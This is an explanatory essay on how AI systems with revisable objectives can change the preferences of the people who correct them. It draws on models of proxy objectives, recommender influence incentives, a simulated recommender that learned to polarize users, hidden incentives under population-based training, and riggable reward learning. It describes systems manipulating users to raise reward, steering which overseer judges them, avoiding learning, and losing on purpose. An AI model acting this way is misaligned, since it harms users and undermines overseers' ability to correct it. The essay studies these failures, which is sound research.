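# When AI systems change the preferences of the people who correct them

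## How revising an AI system's objective relies on a steady human judge

Most AI systems in wide use optimize an objective. A recommender system, the software that decides which videos, posts or articles a person sees next, typically ranks items by the clicks or watch-time it predicts for them. Developers train chatbots to give answers that human raters approve of. The people who build and use these systems also care about whether the time was well spent, whether the content was true, and much else that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. Clicks, watch-time and approval are therefore *proxy objectives*, meaning objectives that cover only part of what people care about.

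One remedy is to keep correcting the proxy. A person or group judges what the system has been doing and changes the objective, and the system then works on the new version until the next correction. This repeated adjustment or replacement of the proxy is called *objective revision*. The *revision signal* is the set of judgments, ratings, choices or clicks on which each revision is based, and the *overseer* is the person or group whose judgments guide the revisions. An overseer doesn't need an official role, so the users of a recommender act as overseers whenever they click or rate.

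Revising an AI system's objective assumes that the overseer's judgment stays steady while the system changes the world. That assumption is doubtful because people's tastes, attention and candour shift, partly under the influence of the systems they are correcting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to how preferences form: if people build their preferences partly through interaction with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. How much this weakens the case for revision depends on what that case assumes, which a small mathematical model shows precisely.

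### A model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes, each a number that the overseer would like to be higher. A utility function U combines these numbers into one score, which rises whenever any attribute rises. A state s is feasible when the constraint function C(s) is at most zero. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

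The system has no access to U. It receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and maximizes that proxy subject to the constraint.

If this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which it is: some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, a fixed incomplete proxy may help for a while, but it will eventually take the overseer's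 utility below any given level, including the level it started at.

The paper's example is a recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue (which they measure through watch-time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space. The model represents these limits with the requirement that the squares of the four numbers add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and leave out the other two.

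If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being, for a total utility of 14.1. The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20. In the paper's simulation, utility climbs, levels off, then drops while the proxy keeps rising. The gain in utility eventually becomes negative for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

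Designers are also unlikely to finish the list of attributes soon. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) analyzes the same gap with tools from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy. It also argues that when AI systems use software tools, the number of ways their work can be good or bad grows combinatorially with the number of tools, while evaluation effort grows at most in proportion to that number. The share of these ways that evaluation covers therefore shrinks toward zero as tools are added. The paper derives this result from axioms and does not measure it in deployed systems. If it is roughly right, overseers will have to keep revising the objective indefinitely, and the quality of their judgment will matter in every revision.

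### What revision guarantees

In the second half of their paper Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the overseer replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the system off. (Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, calls such schemes "dynamic incentive protocols".) The overseer can still put only J attributes into each proxy, so everything turns on which ones to pick. The choice rests on a quantity that may be called *attribute sensitivity*:

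sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, and the denominator is the amount of shared resource that increase would use. Their ratio, the sensitivity, is the utility per unit of resource at the current state of the world. The scarcer an attribute is, the more a small increase is worth. In the recommender example, the sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, so diversity has a sensitivity of 0.25 at level 2 and about 0.06 at level 8.

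Suppose the system lowers an omitted attribute only in order to raise a covered one. The overseer builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any rise in this proxy also raises U, because resources move from attributes where they add little utility to attributes where they add more. Once the state has changed enough, the ranking of sensitivities may have changed too, and the overseer builds a new proxy. As long as the state does not move too far between revisions, each new proxy is guaranteed to improve U until the top J + 1 attributes are all equally sensitive.

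Revision achieves more if the system also holds every attribute outside the proxy constant. The overseer then names the most and least sensitive attributes, the system transfers resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive, and the two repeat the process. This procedure converges to the best feasible state. U rises every round but cannot exceed its maximum, so it must approach a limit. When U can rise no further, all sensitivities are equal and no resources are idle, because otherwise another transfer would raise U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U has diminishing returns (it is concave) and that any mix of two feasible states is also feasible (C is convex), which makes such a state the overall optimum. In the recommender, the optimum gives every attribute a value of 5.

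### Where the guarantees need the same U every time

The argument uses U in three ways. Each new proxy is U with the omitted attributes held at their current values. The sensitivities that determine which attributes go into the proxy measure how fast U changes as each attribute changes. And the convergence proof works because every round raises the value of the same U.

Now let the overseer's utility function change between rounds, so that there is a U₁ for the first round, a U₂ for the second, and so on. Each round still does what it promises. The state after the first round is better than the starting state by the standard of U₁, and the state after the second is better than the state after the first by the standard of U₂. These two facts do not chain together. They leave open whether the state after the second round is better than the starting state by U₁, or by U₂, or by neither. There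 is no longer a single quantity that rises throughout, and the proof has nothing to take a limit of. (Whether the process then comes to rest anyway, goes round in circles or wanders is a separate question, which depends on how the changes come about.)

In an anonymous review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer raised a different objection to the role of U in the paper. The reviewer argued that nobody can find the most sensitive attributes without knowing the true U, and that an overseer who knew it could hand it to the system and skip the revisions. This is a fair point about the theorems as they stand. A reasonable reply is that people can often say what they would like more of right now without being able to state their whole utility function. A reader can say that a news feed has become monotonous, for example, without being able to write down the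 value of diversity for every possible feed. But this reply makes the problem of a changing overseer worse. If nobody writes U down, the only record of it is the overseer's judgments at each round, and nobody can check them against an earlier statement of U to see whether they have changed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the system must not hinder the overseer's ability to adjust the proxy, and the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research in the field, singled out the same condition as crucial. But a system could satisfy this condition and accept every new proxy while changing what the overseer will ask for next.

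Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were studying incompleteness and kept the rest of their model simple. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted on general grounds that a "stationary vector" of numbers could capture human preferences at all. The assumption that preferences stay fixed is widespread, however. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that most alignment methods treat the preferences they elicit as static. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that training on this assumption may implicitly reward systems for influencing their users, which would give a system something to gain from the changes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out.

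### The recommender with a judge who changes

The following numbers are an illustration built on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender and do not come from the paper. The four attributes are still revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, in that order, and the sum of their squares is still limited to 100. The illustration adds only a weight for each attribute, which makes U a weighted sum. The paper's version has weights (1, 1, 1, 1). The sensitivity of an attribute is now its weight divided by twice its level.

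At first, the result matches the theorem. Revision brings the system to 5 of each attribute, where every sensitivity equals 0.1 and U is 20.

Now suppose the overseer's preferences change, perhaps because the design team has spent a year looking at a revenue chart and has come to care about revenue for its own sake. The weights are now (3, 1, 1, 1). The state of the world is the same, but the sensitivity of revenue has jumped from 0.1 to 0.3, so the overseer sees an imbalance to correct. In the first new round, the overseer names revenue and engagement quality, and the system trades quality for revenue until revenue is 6.71 and quality is 2.24. This raises the value of the state from 30 to 32.4 by the new weights but lowers it from 20 to 18.9 by the old ones. The next round takes resources from diversity, and the two values become 33.7 and 17.8. The process settles at about (8.66, 2.89, 2.89,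 2.89).

| Overseer's weights | State where revision stops | Value by those weights | Value by the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 20 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | (8.66, 2.89, 2.89, 2.89) | 34.6 | 17.3 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |

At the resting point for (3, 1, 1, 1), every sensitivity equals 0.173. An overseer who follows the procedure carefully finds no attribute that deserves more resources than another, and stops. In the same state, an overseer with the original weights would find each of the other three attributes three times as sensitive as revenue, and would start moving resources back. The theorem's test for success, equal sensitivities everywhere, can therefore be met even when the overseer's weights have changed.

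The last row describes an overseer who has come to care about almost nothing except revenue. It is a limiting case, because the model requires U to rise at least slightly with every attribute. By the original weights, the outcome is worth 10, which is half of what was attainable and less than the 14.1 the designers would have got by keeping the original two-attribute proxy. With weights of (3, 1, 1, 1), revision still beats keeping the old proxy, 17.3 to 14.1, so revision can still help when the overseer changes. Small changes hardly matter in this example. If the weight on revenue goes from 1 to 1.5, the loss by the original weights is about 0.4 out of 20. Only the proportions among the weights matter, and the loss grows slowly at first and then quickly as they move away from the original ones. This suggests that gradual drift would be easy to overlook early on.

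The larger figure in the third column of the table, 34.6 compared with 20, does not mean that the overseer is better off with the new weights than with the old ones. Doubling all the weights would double the figure without changing which states the overseer prefers. A valid comparison uses the same weights to score both states. Each resting point scores higher under the weights that produced it, with the new one ahead by 34.6 to 30 under the new weights and the old one ahead by 20 to 17.3 under the old weights. The model provides no other standard for choosing between them.

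*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways in which current methods build in a fixed target. A developer may adopt one set of values and keep it, which here means staying with (1, 1, 1, 1) whatever happens to the people concerned. Or the developer may personalize an assistant, so that its target is the user's currently inferred preferences. A personalized assistant would adapt as the overseer's preferences changed to (3, 1, 1, 1) and then to (1, 0, 0, 0), but it would have no way to detect that something had been lost.

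### Wanting, noticing and reporting

In the illustration so far, only the weights change. Real overseers can also change in other ways that produce the same corrections, so it helps to distinguish between what they want, what they notice and what they report.

What people want corresponds to the weights themselves. Taste in food is a familiar example. Liem and Russell (2019), in *The Influence of Taste Liking on the Consumption of Nutrient Rich and Nutrient Poor Foods*, conclude from research on infants and children that people learn to like salt in particular foods, partly through exposure. When Gary Beauchamp and colleagues put adults on a low-sodium diet, the amount of salt the participants liked best in soup or crackers fell by 40 or 50 percent within one to two months, according to the review *Behavioural Nudges, Physico-Chemical Solutions, and Sensory Strategies to Reduce People's Salt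 Consumption*. Better information would not reverse this change, because the participants had made no error about the soup. Telling them how much salt they used to enjoy would not change how it tastes to them now.

An important exception is a change in preference that rests on a false belief. A person who gives up salt after reading an invented health scare may well go back to it on learning the truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a standard technique for such cases, in which the system aims at what the person would prefer if better informed. The paper calls this a partial solution because it handles mistaken beliefs but does not handle cases where informed preferences themselves change, as the salt eaters' did, through drift, deliberate choice or a transformation of outlook.

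People's judgments depend partly on which attributes they notice. *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) studied this in a supermarket in Northern California, where shelf tags left out the 7.375 percent sales tax added at the till. For three weeks, the researchers attached a second tag with the full price to about 750 toiletry products. Sales of those products fell by about 8 percent relative to comparison products and stores. Most shoppers already knew about the tax. In a survey, the median respondent correctly said whether it applied for seven products out of eight. Shoppers cared about money as much as before, but without the second tag, the tax was not in front of them when they chose.

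The experiment covered only one aisle for three weeks, and the new tags might have put people off for unrelated reasons. Chetty and colleagues therefore also compared alcohol taxes across American states from 1970 to 2003, and found that beer consumption responded far more to taxes included in the posted price than to taxes added at the till. A later comment, *Salience and taxation* (2012), attributes 31 percent of the fall in supermarket sales to the correction of false beliefs, rather than to greater attention to the tax. A fifth of shoppers, for example, thought that toothpaste was untaxed. The division hardly matters here, since the tags corrected both problems. Better information can undo a failure to notice, but only if people have it when they make the judgment. Explaining the tax a week earlier would have done little for shoppers who already knew about it.

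What people report can differ from both. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) examined an online labour market where employers rate the workers they hire. The share of workers who received the top rating of five stars rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. For ten months the platform also asked employers for a private rating that nobody else would see. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 percent publicly gave four stars or more, and average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Some employers feared retaliation, and others did not want to hurt the worker's prospects. By comparing the stars with the tone of the written comments, Filippas and colleagues estimate that more than half of the six-year rise came from lower standards. In the published version, Filippas, Horton and Golden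 (2022) show that average ratings rose in five online marketplaces.

Giving these employers more information about the workers would not have helped, because they already knew what they thought. The people reading the ratings needed better information, and the private question gave it to them for a time. When the platform began showing other employers averages of the private ratings, those ratings immediately started to rise, while the tone of the written comments stayed about the same. Keeping individual ratings more or less anonymous did not prevent this, since they still had consequences for the worker. That should worry anyone who relies on objective revision, where the revision signal is designed to have consequences. It is uncertain how far the finding carries over. The employers were sparing a person, and an overseer may not feel the same sympathy for software, but may have other reasons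 to shade an answer, such as a manager who wants the product to ship.

In the four-attribute example, all three kinds of change can produce the same result. An overseer who has come to want revenue three times as much steers the system to (8.66, 2.89, 2.89, 2.89). So does an overseer with the original weights who gives the other three attributes only a third of the attention they deserve, because weights of (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) have the same proportions as (3, 1, 1, 1). So does an overseer who wants and notices the same things as before but finds it prudent to talk as if revenue mattered three times as much. The corrections are identical in all three cases, so the revision signal alone could not distinguish them. The drop from 20 to 17.3 is a loss by the present standards of both the inattentive overseer and the guarded one. A better display could recover it for the first, and a safer way of answering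 could recover it for the second. For the overseer whose wants have changed, the drop is a loss only by their earlier standards, and they would decline to reverse it even if they were fully informed and speaking frankly.

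## When a system gains by changing the person who judges it

The overseer in the last example came to want revenue for its own sake after a year of looking at a chart. The system had nothing to gain from that change, but many systems do gain when their users change. A recommender that gets a point for every click scores higher with people who click readily, so it can raise its score by finding better items for its users or by making them easier to please. Whether making users easier to please raises the score depends on what the objective counts, how far ahead the system plans and how it learns.

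### Influence relative to a baseline

People's tastes change without any help from software, so a claim that a system changed someone needs a comparison. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares the system's policy, meaning the rule that fixes what it does in each situation, with a policy of inaction, under which it does nothing at every step. The *person's state*, written h, is whatever in a person fixes how they evaluate outcomes at a given time, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Over H steps the person passes through a sequence of states h₀, h₁, …, and a policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

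P(h₀, h₁, … | π) ≠ P(h₀, h₁, … | inaction)

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it changes the person's natural course. If even one optimal policy didn't, a designer could choose that policy without doing worse on the objective. A change from the natural course in what the person wants is an *induced preference shift*.

Under this definition, keeping someone the same can count as influence. If a man would have lost interest in gambling but an app keeps him interested, the app has influenced him even though his tastes haven't changed.

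The definition also requires a clear account of what counts as doing nothing. There may not be one for a recommender, since an empty feed is hardly a realistic alternative. In one example, the paper treats ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. With a different default, the same policy could no longer count as influence.

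Teaching and therapy are harder cases for this baseline. If a student who was bored by algebra comes to like it, and would have stayed bored without the lessons, the teacher has influenced the student, as the school intended. In therapy, doing nothing may be the worst option. A client who recovers in treatment but would otherwise have become more depressed has departed from the baseline, while a therapist who never returned the client's calls would count as having no influence. The baseline therefore measures how far a system has moved someone from the course they were on, but not whether that course was good for them.

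### Side effects, influence that pays, and manipulation

The definition of an influence incentive does not depend on why optimal policies change the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of an objective that rewards a system only for behaving randomly. If random behaviour happens to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the change adds nothing to the score. Earlier work used "incentive" only when the system can raise its score *by means of* the change. The broader usage is more cautious, since a person changed by accident has still changed. But a designer needs to know whether the change raises the score or is a side effect, because removing the reward for changing people does not prevent side effects.

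Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a test for whether a system changes users' tastes for its own gain or as a side effect. The test compares the actual policy with the one the same learning process would produce if recommendations had no effect on what users later like. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the actual policy "exploits" *user tampering*. A feed that shows violent films because the user clicks on them today would show them in both cases, so any taste for violence it creates is a side effect. A feed that shows someone an item they dislike, because it will make them click more next week, would not show it if recommendations couldn't change tastes. The test may also flag a policy that differs only because it has learned to keep up with tastes that its recommendations happened to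 change.

Manipulation is a separate matter, because the word ordinarily refers to the means of influence, such as deceiving someone or playing on a weakness. A clinic that earns a bonus for every patient who quits smoking profits from changing its patients, but few people would call it manipulation if the clinic did this by showing them accurate figures on lung cancer. The probabilities in the definition above don't reflect how a change came about, so they can't be used to distinguish the clinic from a swindler.

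### The conspiracy example

Researchers usually model sequential decisions as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that scores each move. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends this to a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, in which each action can change both the world and the person who judges the system. The reward function depends on that person's state, so the same action can get different scores at different times. R_h(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in state h gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

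Someone then has to choose which version of the person scores each step. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Recommenders trained this way usually count users' clicks as they happen. This amounts to *real-time reward*, one of eight candidate objectives in the paper, which is the sum of R_h over all steps, where h is the person's state at each step.

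In the paper's main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self.

| | Score from ordinary Bob | Score from conspiracist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The system shows conspiracies | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts with his ordinary preferences, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. Every later one scores 100 because his preferences have changed by then.

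| Number of steps | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially have wanted the system never to do this, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

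A second example has the same numbers as Bob's case but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she hates the nudge (−100), but once energized she is glad of it (100) and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the trainer here and against the recommender in Bob's case. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so a rule that uses only the scores and probabilities has to treat them alike. Forbidding the recommender while allowing the trainer requires information that the model leaves out, such as whether the person was deceived or had asked for a trainer.

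### Why a long horizon favours influence

Bob's numbers are invented, but the paper's Theorem 1 shows that the pattern is more general. The theorem covers a finite world without chance in which the person has two possible states, h_A at the start and h_B after influence. Getting to h_B takes a particular action in a particular situation that the system can reach, and there is no way back. Write r̄(π, s, h) for the average real-time reward per step, over an endless run, when the system follows policy π from situation s with the person in state h. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s′ the one just after the influencing action. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

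r̄(π, s′, h_B) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, h_A) = g > 0

where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person. In words, if life with the changed person eventually pays more per step than the best available life with the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead should make the change.

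The reason is that influence causes a loss only once, while its benefits continue. Reaching the right situation and taking the influencing action takes a fixed number of steps and loses at most a fixed amount, K. After that, the influencing policy earns about g more per step than its alternatives. A finite world without chance eventually repeats itself under any fixed rule, so the long-run averages exist and the early steps don't affect them. Over H steps the advantage is roughly gH − K, which is positive once H exceeds K/g. For Bob, the influencing policy earns 100H − 200 and inaction earns 10H. The difference is 90H − 200, so influence wins when H is above 2.2. His case falls slightly outside the theorem, because doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self, but the arithmetic is the same for a system that never lets him go back.

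One objection is that −100 is too mild if ordinary Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. He should score the first step at minus a million, and the incentive would vanish at any realistic horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* answers that conspiracist Bob could then raise his scores to restore it, and so on without end. The problem is that real-time reward adds scores from different versions of a person as though they shared a scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person in h_A gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and in h_B gives them 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by five points. Over three steps, inaction throughout earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective favours influence that neither version wants, because h_B scores everything higher.

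### A recommender that learned to polarize

Theorem 1 concerns optimal policies, and a real system might never find one. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore built a small simulation to see whether a standard learning algorithm would. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward from clicks. It never observes the user's opinions, which the simulation represents as the probabilities of clicking on each type of source. For example, a "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing items and 0.1 for each of the others. Showing users content from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. This rule is loosely based on studies of social media.

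The algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans used its simple tabular form rather than the neural-network version common in industry, because the tabular form provably approaches the best policy. For the two left-wing users, it learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing items and observed the response. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked. It then exploited the stronger preference for left-wing items that the right-wing items had produced. It used a similar strategy on the right-wing users but not on the centrist.

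A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this gets more clicks. If the recommender showed the strong-left user 30 left-wing items, it would get 12 clicks on average. If it instead showed seven right-wing items first, and these were enough to push the user to the maximum, they would get 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing items after them would get 17.25, for a total of about 18.

The simulation is weak evidence about real platforms because it includes only five invented users and its polarizing effect was programmed in by hand. It does show that a learner can gain by changing people's opinions without having any concept of opinion, since this one observed only clicks.

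Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why existing remedies for *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, fail here. A click-driven recommender leaves its reward function, a count of clicks, unchanged and acts on the user, who is part of its environment. Several of these remedies require that the user's hidden preferences not affect what the system observes next, but a recommender learns only from the effects of those preferences. Another remedy would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes. This removes the gain from changing the user, but someone who became interested in politics of their own accord would keep getting a feed based on their old tastes.

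### Would a short-sighted system be safe?

If influence lowers reward now and raises it later, a system that optimizes only immediate reward seems to have no incentive to use it. With a horizon of one step, the recommender does not influence ordinary Bob. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes several steps to carry out.

No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence users. In a second example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a misleading clickbait headline gets a higher score than ordinary news from a user who still trusts the feed, but it leaves the user disillusioned and less satisfied with everything that follows. A system with a horizon of one chooses the clickbait because it optimizes only the immediate score. A system with a longer horizon accounts for the later dissatisfaction and shows the news. YouTube explored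 longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile. The paper sketches a case in which a platform extends the horizon to eliminate clickbait, and the system then learns to instill habits that border on addiction.

It is also hard to tell how short-sighted a system is. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners deliberately designed to be short-sighted. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to adopt that behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. They worried that changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive even if the objective stayed the same.

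They devised two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, however, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

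| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that maximizes only its current score should therefore defect. Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a failure, a sign that the learner was giving up reward now to get more later.

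Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Large populations often failed both tests, even though the individual learners were as short-sighted as before. A learner that happened to cooperate got better results in later rounds, so the outer loop tended to copy it. Selection among learners therefore favored actions with later benefits, although no learner had been set up to plan ahead.

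Failures occurred even when the outer loop evaluated one round at a time, so a longer view could not fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the outer loop was also picking up a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and so is receiving the benefit. To test this, they ran Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. A learner that tends to repeat its actions mostly receives the payoffs for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−½), so cooperating can look as good as defecting or better. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

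The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so if one learner gives up reward now to improve its surroundings, another gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners. However, with ten learners and an outer loop that acted every round, cooperation still reached 20 percent in places.

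It did not work well in their simulated news recommender. There, seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time. At lower accuracy, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training.

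These were toy environments, and the researchers built the drift into the news simulation themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans later objected that the learners were simple networks, unlike the deep reinforcement learning that current recommenders use, and designed their own experiment partly to fill that gap. The idea of an outer loop has held up better than the particular setup, because ordinary retraining can create one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows how. Suppose a recommender predicts, for each video, how long the user's whole session will last, and always shows the video with the highest prediction, much as YouTube did in 2016. It chooses each video without planning later ones, but the length of the session also depends on which videos it shows later. The company deploys the system, records the sessions and retrains the predictor on them. Each deployment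 chooses better actions according to the latest estimates, and each retraining estimates how well the new choices work out. Alternating these two steps is a standard method for solving long-horizon problems, so if the estimates are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy that a far-sighted planner would have chosen.

In practice the estimates are noisy, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder what the system picks, so the convergence may be slow or incomplete. Even so, a designer who wants a short-sighted system has to check the longest period covered by any metric the system optimizes, and how the company retrains and selects its models. A team that tries several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is doing something close to population-based training by hand.

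### When the system can steer what it learns

In all these cases the person's reactions feed a fixed formula, such as a count of clicks. Objective revision uses the person's judgments to decide what the formula should be. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied systems that learn their reward function while pursuing it. They describe a learning process by P(R | history), the probability it assigns to each reward function R once the interaction is complete. The history lists everything the system did and observed.

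A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment, which the system cannot alter, settle the right reward function, and the history serves only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history), summed over all environments μ

Otherwise the process is *influenceable*. It is *riggable* if the expected final reward function depends on the policy the system follows. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes are not riggable.

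The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so a child who settles on it gets 10, while one who settles on medicine gets 1. Whether the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the child already knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | Asking the mother gives | Asking the father gives | Learning process |
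|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal chance | Either, 50:50 | Either, 50:50 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Either, 50:50 | Either, 50:50 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact to discover, and it makes no difference which parent the child asks. If their answers are independent, they may disagree, and then the child's choice of parent decides the career, but the child can't tell in advance which career that will be. In the last row, the child chooses an objective by choosing which parent to ask.

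A riggable process can lead to plainly wasteful behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career follows. The child still asks her and ends up with 9, because asking the father would yield only 1. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more under either reward function (10 instead of 9 under the banker's, 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's). The child gives up that point in order to be judged by the more generous function. In a grid-world version of the problem, Armstrong and colleagues found an agent that refused to learn. It knew that both parents would say doctor, but until it asked, its learning rule gave the two careers equal weight. It therefore went straight for the banker's money without asking and credited itself with 4.9 points. Under the doctor's reward function, which it avoided by not asking, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned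 0.9.

An unriggable learning process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss will tell a chess program whether its goal is for white or black to win, and will also give it the matching pieces. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the goals but not the pieces. Each goal still has a 50 percent chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program benefits from the swap because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

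An overseer can play the same role as the parents in the example. If one policy would leave the overseer in state h_A and another in h_B, and the overseer would ask for a different objective in each state, then the objective the system can expect to receive depends on its own policy, so the revision process is riggable. The system can influence the objective without changing the overseer, by choosing whom to consult or when, just as neither parent in the example changes their mind. Conversely, a system whose objective was settled last year may change its overseer a great deal without affecting that objective. A riggable process lets a system steer its own revision, but the system can do this deliberately only if it can foresee the overseer's answers.

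Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by changing the question it is meant to answer. If a system is told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximize the reward that *would* have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on. This applies the inaction baseline to the objective. But a system built this way would ignore an overseer's corrections to the objective if they were prompted by its conduct, because nobody would have written them had it stayed off. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", and that avoiding this means settling a great deal rigorously in advance. Objective revision was attractive in the first place because nobody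 knew how to settle that much in advance.

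## Models of how recommendations change tastes

The polarizing strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation worked only because of the rule they had chosen for how users respond to what they see. Other researchers have studied such rules directly. Their models use a formula to calculate a person's next state from the person's present state h and the item a recommender shows. Tastes settle under some formulas and become extreme under others, so it matters a good deal which formula best describes real people.

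### Interest in one item at a time

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user as having a separate level of interest in each item. The user's interest in item a at time t is hₜ(a), which can be any number, with large positive values for keen interest and large negative values for dislike. An item can also stand for a whole category, such as war films.

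The paper's main concept is *degeneracy*, meaning that tastes move arbitrarily far from where they began. The distance ‖hₜ − h₀‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in interest over all items. Tastes are *weakly degenerate* if, with probability one, this distance eventually exceeds every bound, though it may later fall back (lim sup ‖hₜ − h₀‖ = ∞). They are *strongly degenerate* if, with probability one, it eventually exceeds every bound and stays above it (lim ‖hₜ − h₀‖ = ∞).

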